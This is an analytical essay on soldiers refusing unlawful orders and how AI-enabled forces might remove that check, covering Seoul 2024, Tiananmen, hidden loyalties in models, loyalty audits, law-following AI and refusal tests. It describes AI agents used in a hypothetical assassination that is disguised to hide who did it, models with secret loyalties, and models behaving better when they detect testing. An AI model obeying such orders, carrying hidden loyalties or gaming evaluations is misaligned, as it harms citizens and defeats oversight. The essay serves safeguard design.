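On May 18, Major General Xu Qinxian, who was in hospital with kidney stones, went to his regional headquarters to receive an order. He was to send 15,000 armed troops of China's 38th Group Army into Beijing, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to enforce martial law against pro-democracy protesters. These details come from his secret court-martial on March 17, 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reported that a six-hour video of the trial later leaked onto YouTube.

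In *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*, a transcript published by Human Rights in China (2025), Xu says he told his superiors that a mass political movement needed a political solution. He thought that the police should be enough and that any field army should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that soldiers in Beijing would face good and bad people in the same crowd, without the clear lines of a battle. He also warned that whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history".

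Xu refused only on his own behalf. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned his army's political commissar and passed on the order. He told the court that the unit should have carried it out but that he had been unwilling to take part. As a defendant, he had good reason to play down his defiance, but the commissar also testified that Xu had passed on the order.

The army went in without Xu and opened fire on civilians on June 3 and 4, according to NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders*, and his own 38th Army was among the units that shot people. Xu received a five-year prison sentence, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. His refusal hardly delayed the leadership, which had about two weeks to find another commander and already had tens of thousands of other soldiers to send.

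East Germany's leaders, who had publicly backed the Beijing crackdown, faced growing protests that autumn. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready to stop them. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The conductor Kurt Masur, three local party officials and two other citizens jointly appealed for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, phoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. When none came in time, he told the police to hold back unless the crowd attacked them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

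Leipzig shows how much a government can depend on the official on the spot. Hackenberg would not take responsibility for a massacre without support from Berlin. With an automated force, the leaders could have bypassed him, though Krenz's hesitation suggests that some of them didn't want a massacre either. Historians have found no order to shoot the marchers, so Leipzig is not a clear case of soldiers refusing one.

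### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea offers better evidence that refusal can work. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him lift it. Lawmakers voted to do so at 1:02 a.m., so the troops had two hours and 35 minutes to stop the vote.

Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several officers who used up that time. Helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because the crews would not clearly explain the purpose of the flight, delaying them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The chief legal officer of the army's 1st Corps advised that the orders were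 illegal, and the corps sent nobody.

Many others complied. According to Won, other army corps sent troops. Soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly, and police sealed its gates, so some lawmakers had to climb the walls. All seven lawyers at the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the National Election Commission's servers, but troops still entered the commission's offices, took the phones of staff on duty and photographed its computer system.

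It is also unclear who refused. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, said he received an order to drag lawmakers out but did not pass it on, according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). One of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak phoned shortly before the vote and did pass the order on, including an instruction to cut the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Officers who might face prosecution had a strong motive to remember themselves as reluctant. But nobody dragged the lawmakers out, so at least some soldiers must have held back.

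The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and the passive conduct of troops and police, according to the judgment reproduced in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025). ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports that the court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none.

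The criminal cases are continuing. In February 2026 a court convicted Yoon of rebellion and sentenced him to life in prison for using soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly, arrest opponents and rule unchecked, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). His former defence minister was sentenced to 30 years and his former prime minister to 15, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). Yoon has appealed, saying he only wanted to alert the public that the opposition was paralysing the state. Prosecutors want the death penalty, though South Korea has executed nobody since 1997, according to Arab News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*. The appeal court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according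 to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

Yoon also used his bodyguards to resist arrest. In early January 2025 the presidential security service turned back the investigators who came for him. The investigators arrested him later that month, when most of the guards did not resist. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly for this obstruction, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026). So even a small force can delay law enforcement as long as it stays loyal, and machines built to obey the president might have resisted the second time too.

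Refusal worked better in Seoul than in Beijing largely because there was so little time to stop the vote in Seoul. A 40-minute delay used up about a quarter of it. The officers in Seoul also had an elected assembly to protect, which could end the crisis without them, while Xu had no comparable institution to wait for.

### What research finds about defections

Research on protest movements offers broader evidence of how much refusal matters. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against states between 1900 and 2006. They counted each campaign as one case, however many protests or battles it involved, and judged its success by comparing its stated aims with the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

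Stephan and Chenoweth attribute part of this difference to defections, in which soldiers, police or officials withdraw their support from the government, for example by ceasing to obey orders. Security forces have more to lose, politically and personally, by shooting unarmed people than by shooting rebels. Changing sides is also safer for them when the opposition is not trying to kill them. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that such shifts in loyalty are probably among the most important influences on when mass campaigns succeed. She gave the example of Serbia in 2000, where the security forces' loyalty shifted after Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election.

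Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, studied 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006. Large crowds and defections both predicted success for nonviolent campaigns, but became less likely as a campaign went on. Nonviolent campaigns had an advantage over armed revolt only for the first several years.

These studies support Forethought's premise, but they may overstate how much defections cause success, because soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing. Research summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* likewise found that dividing the security forces affects defection by changing their view of who will win. The effect depends on whether a government divided them to prevent coups or to let each part specialise.

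Even without robot soldiers, governments have also become better at surviving protest. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a newer version of the data, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen since 2001. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in the 2010s to savvier governments and to changes in the movements themselves. An automated force would remove protesters' chance to win over the soldiers. They could still strike, at least until AI could do their jobs.

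### People, suppliers and rival commands

One objection is that an automated force would still need many people. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were using millions of drones a year, but people piloted most of them, and others had to build, charge, arm and repair them. Any of these people could refuse to help a coup. Davidson and his colleagues reply that robots could eventually do this work too. They cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 after mass production. But they accept that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at every task.

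An automated force's need for supply and repair would protect a country better against a long dictatorship than against a sudden coup. The outcome in Seoul was decided in less than three hours, and machines that were already fuelled and armed would hardly have needed mechanics in that time. A leader also would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

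The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers, even for its most classified networks. This is another obstacle, especially for a company head trying to exploit a secret loyalty in the company's models, because that loyalty would not automatically spread to other suppliers' models. The protection would weaken if the armed forces came to depend on whichever company had the best model, or if that company's AI designed the other suppliers' weapons. A single national AI project would remove most of this protection.

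Divided commands would hinder a rebellious general more than a president. The general controls one part of the armed forces and has to worry that the rest will resist, but an American president commands all federal forces. Separate commands restrain a president only if the people or systems in them can reject an unlawful order. National Guard units are a partial exception because state governors normally control them, although a president can sometimes take command of them.

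The most serious objection is that human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. Chinese troops did so in Beijing, and William Calley's platoon did at My Lai. Even in Seoul, most units that received orders appear to have moved. If human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, replacing soldiers with machines might remove less protection than Forethought fears. An AI force that dependably refused illegal orders could even be an improvement.

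But soldiers can check a leader even if not every soldier would refuse an illegal order. In Seoul, only a few people in key positions needed to hesitate, and Yoon could not know beforehand who they would be. Identical copies of one AI system would probably all react to an order in much the same way, so if the system failed to recognise an order as illegal, every copy would obey it. A leader could also test the system's reaction in private before giving the order.

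A machine trained to follow the law might well fail to recognise an unlawful order. Yoon insisted that martial law was within his powers, and the Constitutional Court took four months to settle the matter. The machine would have had to decide within minutes. Colonel Kim could ask what the helicopters were for and withhold permission until he got a clear answer, without having to settle the constitutional question.

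### How far automation has gone

Forethought's argument depends on several developments. The closest are in hacking and in exclusive access to the best models, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is an example of both. Machines that could occupy a capital are much further off, because people still do most of an army's physical work.

| What an AI-enabled coup would need | Position in late 2026 | Sign that the gap is closing |
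|---|---|---|
| Machines that fully replace soldiers | AI proposes targets and helps fly drones, but people approve strikes and hold ground | A few operators run a force that can do a whole battalion's work |
| Forces near the seat of government | Human police, guards and troops protect capitals | Armed autonomous systems patrol cities or guard leaders |
| Obedience to one person over the law | The Pentagon is revising its rules on autonomous weapons | New rules demand obedience to the chain of command but say nothing about unlawful orders |
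| Supply and repair without people | Human crews fuel, arm and mend the machines | Bases can operate for weeks with almost no staff |
| Dependence on one AI developer | The Pentagon has several suppliers | Most military systems come to rely on one company's models |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Companies and agencies restrict some models | Legislators, auditors and most of a lab's own staff lose access |

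The first and third rows matter most for a head of state, who already commands the forces and would only need them to stop refusing orders. A company head would depend more on the last two rows. Progress in one row can also make another more dangerous. For example, a small automated force around the capital is a much greater risk if its rules put the president's orders above the law.

The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons may be the first of these signs to appear. Trump's demand that such weapons respect the chain of command could mean only that they should not act on their own. But human soldiers who respect the chain of command also have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A directive that required machines to obey the chain of command without requiring them to refuse such orders would be a step towards singular loyalty.

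Automating military office work deserves as much attention as automating weapons. Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters by withholding a routine approval, and software could take over such approvals far sooner than robots could replace infantry. The lawyers in Seoul also contributed through office work, by giving advice. A government that automated flight clearances, the release of ammunition and legal review could remove many opportunities for refusal while its soldiers were still human. It would probably describe each change as a way to save time, which would often be true.

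## Whether companies and AI models should be able to refuse military orders

If software takes over routine approvals like the one Colonel Kim withheld in Seoul, the company that trained it will influence which requests it approves. Theories of civilian control are about soldiers and politicians, so they largely leave out that company. Brooks, a law professor who has held senior posts in the Defense and State departments, thinks these theories now leave out much of the danger to democracy.

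Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Donald Trump set up in January 2025 under Elon Musk. A small team of computer experts took control of the government's payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks it had put thousands of federal employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending, using AI to help pick the targets. Many of the agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term quickly complied.

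DOGE is good evidence that a few people can coerce a bureaucracy through its computers. It doesn't show that armed force matters less, because the team had the president's authority, and guards would still have stopped an employee who ignored a cancelled pass. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, is a clearer example of private power. Musk declined to provide service in Crimea, so Ukrainian forces could not use it there during a planned attack on a Russian-controlled target.

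In a War on the Rocks article that Lebanon24 summarised, Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches at West Point, calls AI the greatest challenge to American civil–military relations since the atomic bomb. The state already has to keep its army in line with the constitution, he writes, and now also has to keep the army's AI in line with human aims. Lipsky thinks the two problems are alike because armies and AI systems can both do great harm, both need some freedom to do their work, and outsiders struggle to see how either works. Overseers also judge both largely by how they perform in training.

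AI models differ from officers in responsibility, because a court can punish an officer who obeys a criminal order but can't punish a model. Lipsky would therefore have officers make the decisions that need human judgement about force. But he doubts that having a human in the decision process is sufficient if that person doesn't understand the system well enough to catch its mistakes. Officers who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it.

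### How a company can refuse

Pentagon officials argued in their dispute with Anthropic that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. A Pentagon veteran makes the same case in Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*, objecting to any company holding "an effective veto" over national defence. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president who fights badly. If civilians have what Feaver calls "the right to be wrong", a company that blocks a lawful policy takes that right from them.

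Yet the same article says that a human must stay in the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) and that AI must not expand domestic surveillance. Those are close to the two limits Anthropic wanted, so the disagreement is mostly about who should set them.

How much a refusal damages democratic control depends on the form it takes.

- A company can decline to sell. The government then buys elsewhere or asks Congress for the power to compel it, so the damage is small as long as good alternatives exist.
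- It can sell under a contract that rules out some uses. Officials know the terms before they sign and can reject them.
- It can train the model to decline certain tasks. The limit then takes effect at the moment of use, possibly in battle, and the buyer may not know exactly where it lies.
- It can switch off a service that the armed forces are already using. One person could then decide the outcome of an operation without warning.

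The last of these is very hard to defend. The first two are ordinary commerce, and they amount to a veto only when the company has no serious competitor.

On the other side, "all lawful uses" is a weaker protection than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful and a court may never review their decision. In the late 1960s, for example, the Army secretly gathered information on civilian protesters. The Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over this in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance had done them any specific harm. The public knew about the programme only because Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, had exposed it in 1970. If AI had done the surveillance, far fewer people in the Army would have known enough to expose it.

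Companies are a poor substitute for people like Pyle. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid suppliers from keeping any data, so a company can't see what its model is doing. A company may also abandon its scruples if its managers change their minds.

But a model could refuse illegal orders without its maker having a veto. Congress could require every military model to refuse them, and the refusals would then enforce a law rather than a company's policy. The appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic over limits the company had chosen. A limit imposed by Congress would have a much stronger legal basis.

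### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a rule of this kind. In high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents would refuse to act illegally on their users' behalf. They would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and court decisions themselves and to consult human lawyers in hard cases, whereas earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

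They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. In Feaver's formula, the cost of punishment (c) is zero for a machine, because nobody can jail it or cut its pension. The only deterrent left is the risk to the boss, and a president who expects immunity may see little risk.

*Law-Following AI* illustrates this with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to a team of military AI hacking agents. The agents learn that the president's opponent will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, so they take over the steering and send the bus over the edge. They copy a foreign group's coding style to hide who did it. In Justice Sotomayor's version of the scenario, the order goes to human Navy SEALs, who could have refused it.

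Replacing officials with AI can also leave victims with nobody to sue. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden for damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law would not count it as a person. The staff would have acted in good faith, and the state might be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI agents out of such jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the government should verify in advance that agents follow the law, even when someone tells them to break it.

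O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out the simpler option of keeping AI agents out of government, but they doubt it would work well. The public would lose faster and better services, foreign rivals might not do the same, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise private AI agents.

The proposal looks easier to carry out legally than technically. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person, and finds a parallel in Spanish law. A legislature could create such duties fairly quickly, but nobody can yet prove that training will make a model obey them under pressure. Even supporters are cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

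### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave, and its standard for refusing requests goes beyond legality. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. It may object and decline, but it should not use sabotage or deception.

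An order can be legal but illegitimate if a leader changes the law first. If an intimidated legislature legalised the arrest of opposition leaders, a law-following system might help to arrest them, while a model that considered legitimacy might refuse. But letting a model judge legitimacy gives it, and the company that trained it, discretion that no voter granted. According to Lebanon24, Lipsky makes a related complaint that Claude's constitution relies heavily on values and lacks the firm rules of the American constitution, which sets out who may decide what.

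The comparison with a soldier is also imperfect, because a soldier in the street can see whether the protesters are peaceful, while a model may know only what its user has told it. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledged that it doesn't fully fit some specialised ones, so it is an uncertain guide to how a military version would behave.

### A doubtful order under three designs

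Suppose a protest march is due to pass an Army base in two days. A defence intelligence official orders an AI system to identify the organisers and list their home addresses, employers and regular contacts, using social media posts and phone-location data bought from brokers. The official says this is to protect the base.

This may be lawful. Commanders are entitled to protect their bases, and the law on purchased data is unsettled. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have argued that they can buy similar data without one. But the Privacy Act restricts the records that agencies may keep on how people use their First Amendment rights, and knowing the organisers' employers seems unlikely to help protect a base.

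A fully obedient system compiles the list in minutes. If the official is honest, the base is a little safer and the elected government has what it asked for. But an official who wants to intimidate critics can use the list just as easily, and perhaps nobody else knows it exists.

A system that refuses only plainly unlawful orders would produce the same list, because this order isn't plainly unlawful. It would refuse if the official admitted to wanting the organisers fired for criticising the president. A dishonest official would soon learn to hide this motive, or would ask for the names and the employers in separate requests. Human soldiers work under much the same rule, but an uneasy analyst can ask questions or tell a colleague about the job.

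The system could instead refuse whenever the chance that an order is unlawful passes some lower threshold. Let q be that chance, H the harm from obeying an unlawful order and D the damage from refusing a lawful one. On average, refusing is better when

q × H > (1 − q) × D

which is the same as

q > D / (D + H)

If wrongly listing the organisers would do 30 units of harm (H) and wrongly refusing would do 20 (D), the threshold is 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4, so the system would refuse an order that had an even chance of being unlawful. If the order were instead to shoot down a drone flying towards the base, refusing might lead to many deaths. D could then be 270, and with H still at 30 the threshold would rise to 0.9, so no single threshold suits both office work and combat.

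Under the third design, the system refers doubtful orders to a human authority. It could immediately carry out the parts nobody would dispute, such as estimating the size of the crowd and looking for threats of violence. It would send the request for names to a lawyer, with a note explaining the doubt.

| Version of the order | Full obedience | Refusal of plainly unlawful orders | Referral to a human |
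|---|---|---|---|
| List the organisers "to protect the base" | Makes the list | Makes the list | Estimates the crowd and asks a lawyer about the names |
| List the organisers so that officials can get them fired | Makes the list | Refuses | Refuses and reports the request |
| Shoot down an armed drone approaching the base | Fires | Fires | Fires and sends a record for later review |

For the protest, referral is clearly the best of the three, since two days is enough time to get an answer. But its value depends heavily on who answers. If the question goes to the official's boss, and the boss wanted the list, referral achieves nothing. A military lawyer is only somewhat better when the president can dismiss the services' top lawyers, as Trump did in 2025. A judge or an inspector outside the department would be slower but harder to pressure.

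False alarms would also be a problem. Imagine a command that gives its AI 100,000 orders a month, of which 100 are unlawful. A system that flags 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones would refer 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones to a lawyer. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 182 hours, a little more than one lawyer's working month. That is a modest workload, but there is a greater risk that a lawyer who sees ten false alarms for every real one will start approving flagged orders without reading them.

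In combat, there may be no time to refer an order to a person. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that current forms of human oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed and need to be redesigned. Referral therefore suits surveillance, arrests and troop movements at home much better than air defence. These domestic orders matter most in a self-coup, although a president attempting one would surely call them urgent.

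### Testing how models respond

A system can refuse or refer the right orders only if it recognises them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time on these tasks. Models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would do.

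Even a model that knows the law might not refuse a president's illegal order. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to avoid illegal acts, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well the models comply. Forethought considers the current ways of measuring models' lawfulness and resistance to pressure inadequate and wants researchers to build better ones.

A useful test would present pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether the target is an enemy officer or an American senator. It would count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. Testers could also attribute the order to the president, invent an emergency, or split the task into innocent-looking pieces.

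Suppose a model refused all of 3,000 unlawful test orders. By the rule of thumb used earlier for coups, it might still obey up to 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, of such orders. For the imaginary command with 100 unlawful orders a month, that would be at most about one obeyed order a year. But the estimate holds only if real orders resemble the test orders, and a plotter would look for one the testers had not thought of. Some models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

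### Several suppliers

Buying from several companies protects the armed forces against a veto by any one company and hidden loyalties in any one company's models. It could also help an official who wants to break the law, because the official needs to find only one model that will follow illegal orders.

Suppose each of three models has a 0.8 chance of refusing a particular unlawful order, independently of the others. If the official can try all three, the chance that at least one obeys is

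1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Suppose a single model has a 0.2 chance of approving an order it should refuse. If three models must all approve the order and their errors are independent, the chance that it goes through is 0.2³, or less than 1 per cent. In practice the models would share many of the same blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, for the most dangerous actions the armed forces should use rival models to check each other, instead of letting each office choose its favourite.

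### Limits on what one person can command

For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests capping how much force any one person can direct, requiring several people to authorise some actions, and geofencing weapons so that they don't work in certain places. These measures address the danger of a leader with a small automated force near the capital. A president would still be commander in chief but, as now, would have to work through other people to use a large force.

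These limits have military drawbacks. An enemy could paralyse a force by killing or cutting off the people who must authorise its actions. The rules would therefore need exceptions for a real attack, which a plotter could try to exploit. The case of the Minuteman crews, who had their own codes, suggests that the limits would also fail if the unit they restrain could change the settings.

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Forethought wants Congress to put limits into law. The annual defence and intelligence bills are a realistic way to do this, since Congress has to pass them every year and can add provisions that would have difficulty passing alone. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting a democracy achieves little if the country then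 loses to a foreign rival.

### Oversight by Congress

Forethought would require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that reviews intelligence surveillance. The proposal would also make it easier for whistleblowers in national security agencies to speak to Congress, and give the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine military AI.

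AI agents are in one respect easier to oversee than people, because they automatically leave records of their work that other AI systems can search. In the protest example, an automatic report might reach a committee before the march began, whereas what the Army was doing in the 1960s came out only because Pyle revealed it. But a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted, and the reports would deter nobody if the committee ignored them.

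Lipsky proposes a new oversight body modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission and a committee in Congress. The new body could be a select committee or a joint commission of government institutions, and would have a fixed lifetime so that it didn't develop permanent interests. The 1946 precedent is mixed, because the commission eventually gave the bombs to the military, while the committee helped to get locks put on them. This suggests that a committee with its own technical staff would be better than a civilian agency that holds the models. A fixed lifetime seems riskier, because a president who disliked the body could wait for it to expire.

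### Loyalty audits

An audit for hidden loyalties could begin by giving a model the same order many times, changing only the names. If the model will investigate one politician's finances but not another's, it may have a hidden loyalty. Auditors would also examine the training data, the record of who changed it, and the model's internal activity. They would need full access to the weights and jobs that don't depend on the company or the president.

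Auditing models for hidden loyalties is the weakest of the safeguards on technical grounds, because auditors could run millions of tests without finding the cue that activates a hidden loyalty. They may have more success investigating the people involved, since someone has to plant the loyalty, and secure logs of each training run would make that harder to hide.

### Military rules set in training

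Lipsky suggests two ways the Pentagon could make its AI comply with the Constitution, the law and military policy. It could add standing instructions to models that companies have trained for other purposes, or military experts and developers could write a code of behaviour and use it to train models for the armed forces. He considers the second more ambitious because the rules would shape the model from the start.

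Officials can quickly change a model's standing instructions. This helps when the law changes, but it also makes it easy to delete the instruction to refuse unlawful orders. Rules that a model learned in training are harder to remove, but someone who has the weights and knows how to retrain the model could still remove them.

Lipsky's plan gives the armed forces a large role in writing the code that would govern their own conduct. Forethought wants researchers to work through difficult cases and win broad public support for a minimum set of constraints, including a refusal to help overthrow civilian government. Congress could then approve that minimum and leave the military details to officers, much as it already does with the code of military justice.

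That will take years, and so will reliable loyalty audits. Caps on command and logs held outside the Pentagon could come much sooner, because neither requires anyone to understand what is happening inside a model.

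## China, where the armed forces belong to the party

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Chinese Communist Party, and its first task is to keep the party in power. Mao Zedong said in 1938 that the party commands the gun and the gun must never command the party. China has neither of the safeguards that American proposals for restraining military AI rely on, which are limits set by Congress and soldiers who swear loyalty to a constitution.

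Kohn's definition of civilian control can cover this arrangement, because leaders outside the professional armed forces make the main decisions. But no law has authority over those leaders. The party also controls the courts and the legislature, so an officer who doubts an order has no independent body to turn to. Party leaders condemn the idea that the army should serve the state instead of the party. In practice, loyalty to the party now means loyalty to Xi Jinping, its general secretary.

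### The chairman, the commissars and the committees

The Central Military Commission (CMC), which usually has seven members, commands the armed forces. Formally there are two commissions, one belonging to the party and one to the state, with nearly identical membership. In his chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, Mark Stokes traces the commission's power to the party's Central Committee rather than to any legal authority of the state.

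Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission and is its only civilian member. Under the "chairman responsibility system", he has the final say on every important military question. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, held the same post but left much of the army's business to two generals who served as vice-chairmen. The party later accused both generals of taking bribes for promotions. Xi had the chairman's authority written into the party's constitution in 2017.

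Every commander of a regiment or larger unit works beside a political commissar of equal rank, who is responsible for loyalty, morale and personnel. Both sit on the unit's party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. The commissar is usually its secretary. In an emergency the commander may act first and explain to the committee afterwards. Discipline inspectors report upwards through a separate channel.

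A plotter would therefore have to win over at least two people in each unit, either of whom could gain by reporting the other. In Singh's terms, this makes it harder for officers to coordinate. But commissars and committees also influence promotions, so they can sell them. An officer who has bought a post may feel loyal to the seller, so a system designed to secure loyalty to the party can instead create loyalty to individuals.

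### The threat to the Lop Nur test base

Mao faced a possible nuclear threat from one of his commanders during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign he launched in 1966 against supposed enemies within the party. Young radicals called Red Guards attacked officials across the country, including in Xinjiang, the far western region that contains the Lop Nur nuclear test base. Wang Enmao was the region's party chief and military commander.

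Stokes writes, without citing a source, that Wang threatened in February 1967 to take the base by force if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards. In the same book, Tertrais dates the episode to around December 1966 and calls it an "indirect threat", apparently relying on a 1987 book by Leonard Spector. The two accounts could describe different stages of one quarrel or be two versions of a rumour.

Kulacki (2015) gives another reason to be careful with Stokes's account. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* criticises an unnamed case study, evidently Stokes's, for suggesting that radicals had pushed through an unauthorised test of a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966. Chinese histories trace the decision to a March meeting chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, before the Cultural Revolution began, and the article the case study cites also describes Mao and Zhou authorising the test. Kulacki doesn't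 dispute the story about Wang, but the error makes an unsourced claim in the same chapter harder to trust. The Chinese histories also call for caution, since the state approved them and keeps the archives closed.

Evidence from the time is suggestive at best. In April 1967 the CIA thought Beijing might have struck bargains with individual commanders in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia, like those made with warlords in the 1930s (CIA, 1967). That would fit a threat against the base, but Beijing had ample reason to bargain with a commander on the Soviet border even without one. Rumours of mutiny were also common. In January 1967 the New Zealand Press Association's *Chinese Army Split Reported* relayed a claim that forces in Inner Mongolia had turned against Mao. Japanese correspondents had read the claim on wall posters in Beijing.

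Wang probably did warn Beijing in some form, but the evidence doesn't establish that he planned to seize the base. Seizing it would not have given him the arsenal, because China stored its warheads in neighbouring Qinghai, but he could have disrupted preparations for the country's first hydrogen bomb test, which took place that June. He seems to have wanted protection from the Red Guards rather than to replace Mao. According to *Xinjiang and Wang Enmao* (2009), Wang lost power in Xinjiang but was prominent there again by late 1981, so the party either did not believe he had threatened its bomb or had forgiven him.

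Mao's supporters also endangered the nuclear weapons programme. Stokes reports that in January 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, had the group intercepted. Kulacki writes that officials feared Red Guards would commandeer the train due to carry warheads to the October test. In March, after troops in Qinghai killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office, Zhou put the nuclear weapons factory there under army control.

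By 1969 the leadership had begun moving the main warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi, deep in the interior. It may have done so because it feared a Soviet attack as well as unrest. That October, Defence Minister Lin Biao put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious.

The system that emerged kept warheads away from the troops who would fire them. A separate organisation looked after the warheads on the commission's behalf and joined them to missiles only at times of high readiness or occasionally for training. This put control ahead of speed, and in 1991 analysts in the missile force complained that launch units had too little training with live warheads. China has since built a much larger arsenal, including missile submarines and silos, which will make that separation harder to maintain.

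### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Xi has removed almost every general he appointed to the commission in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, for corruption. At the same time it expelled Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political work department. That department oversees the commissars, so the purge had reached the official most responsible for other officers' loyalty.

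On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. Zhang's father had fought alongside Xi's in the civil war. The two were the last generals on the commission with combat experience, gained against Vietnam decades earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026).

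The state commission dropped both men on August 28, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported, and the party's leaders approved their expulsion in September. At a Central Committee meeting in late October, the party confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials. Sixteen came from the military, according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), a commentary that calls this a record for a single meeting.

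The commission now consists of Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's discipline inspection. The October meeting promoted Zhang to the Politburo, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics, calculated that 74 per cent of members attended the meeting, the lowest share since Mao's time.

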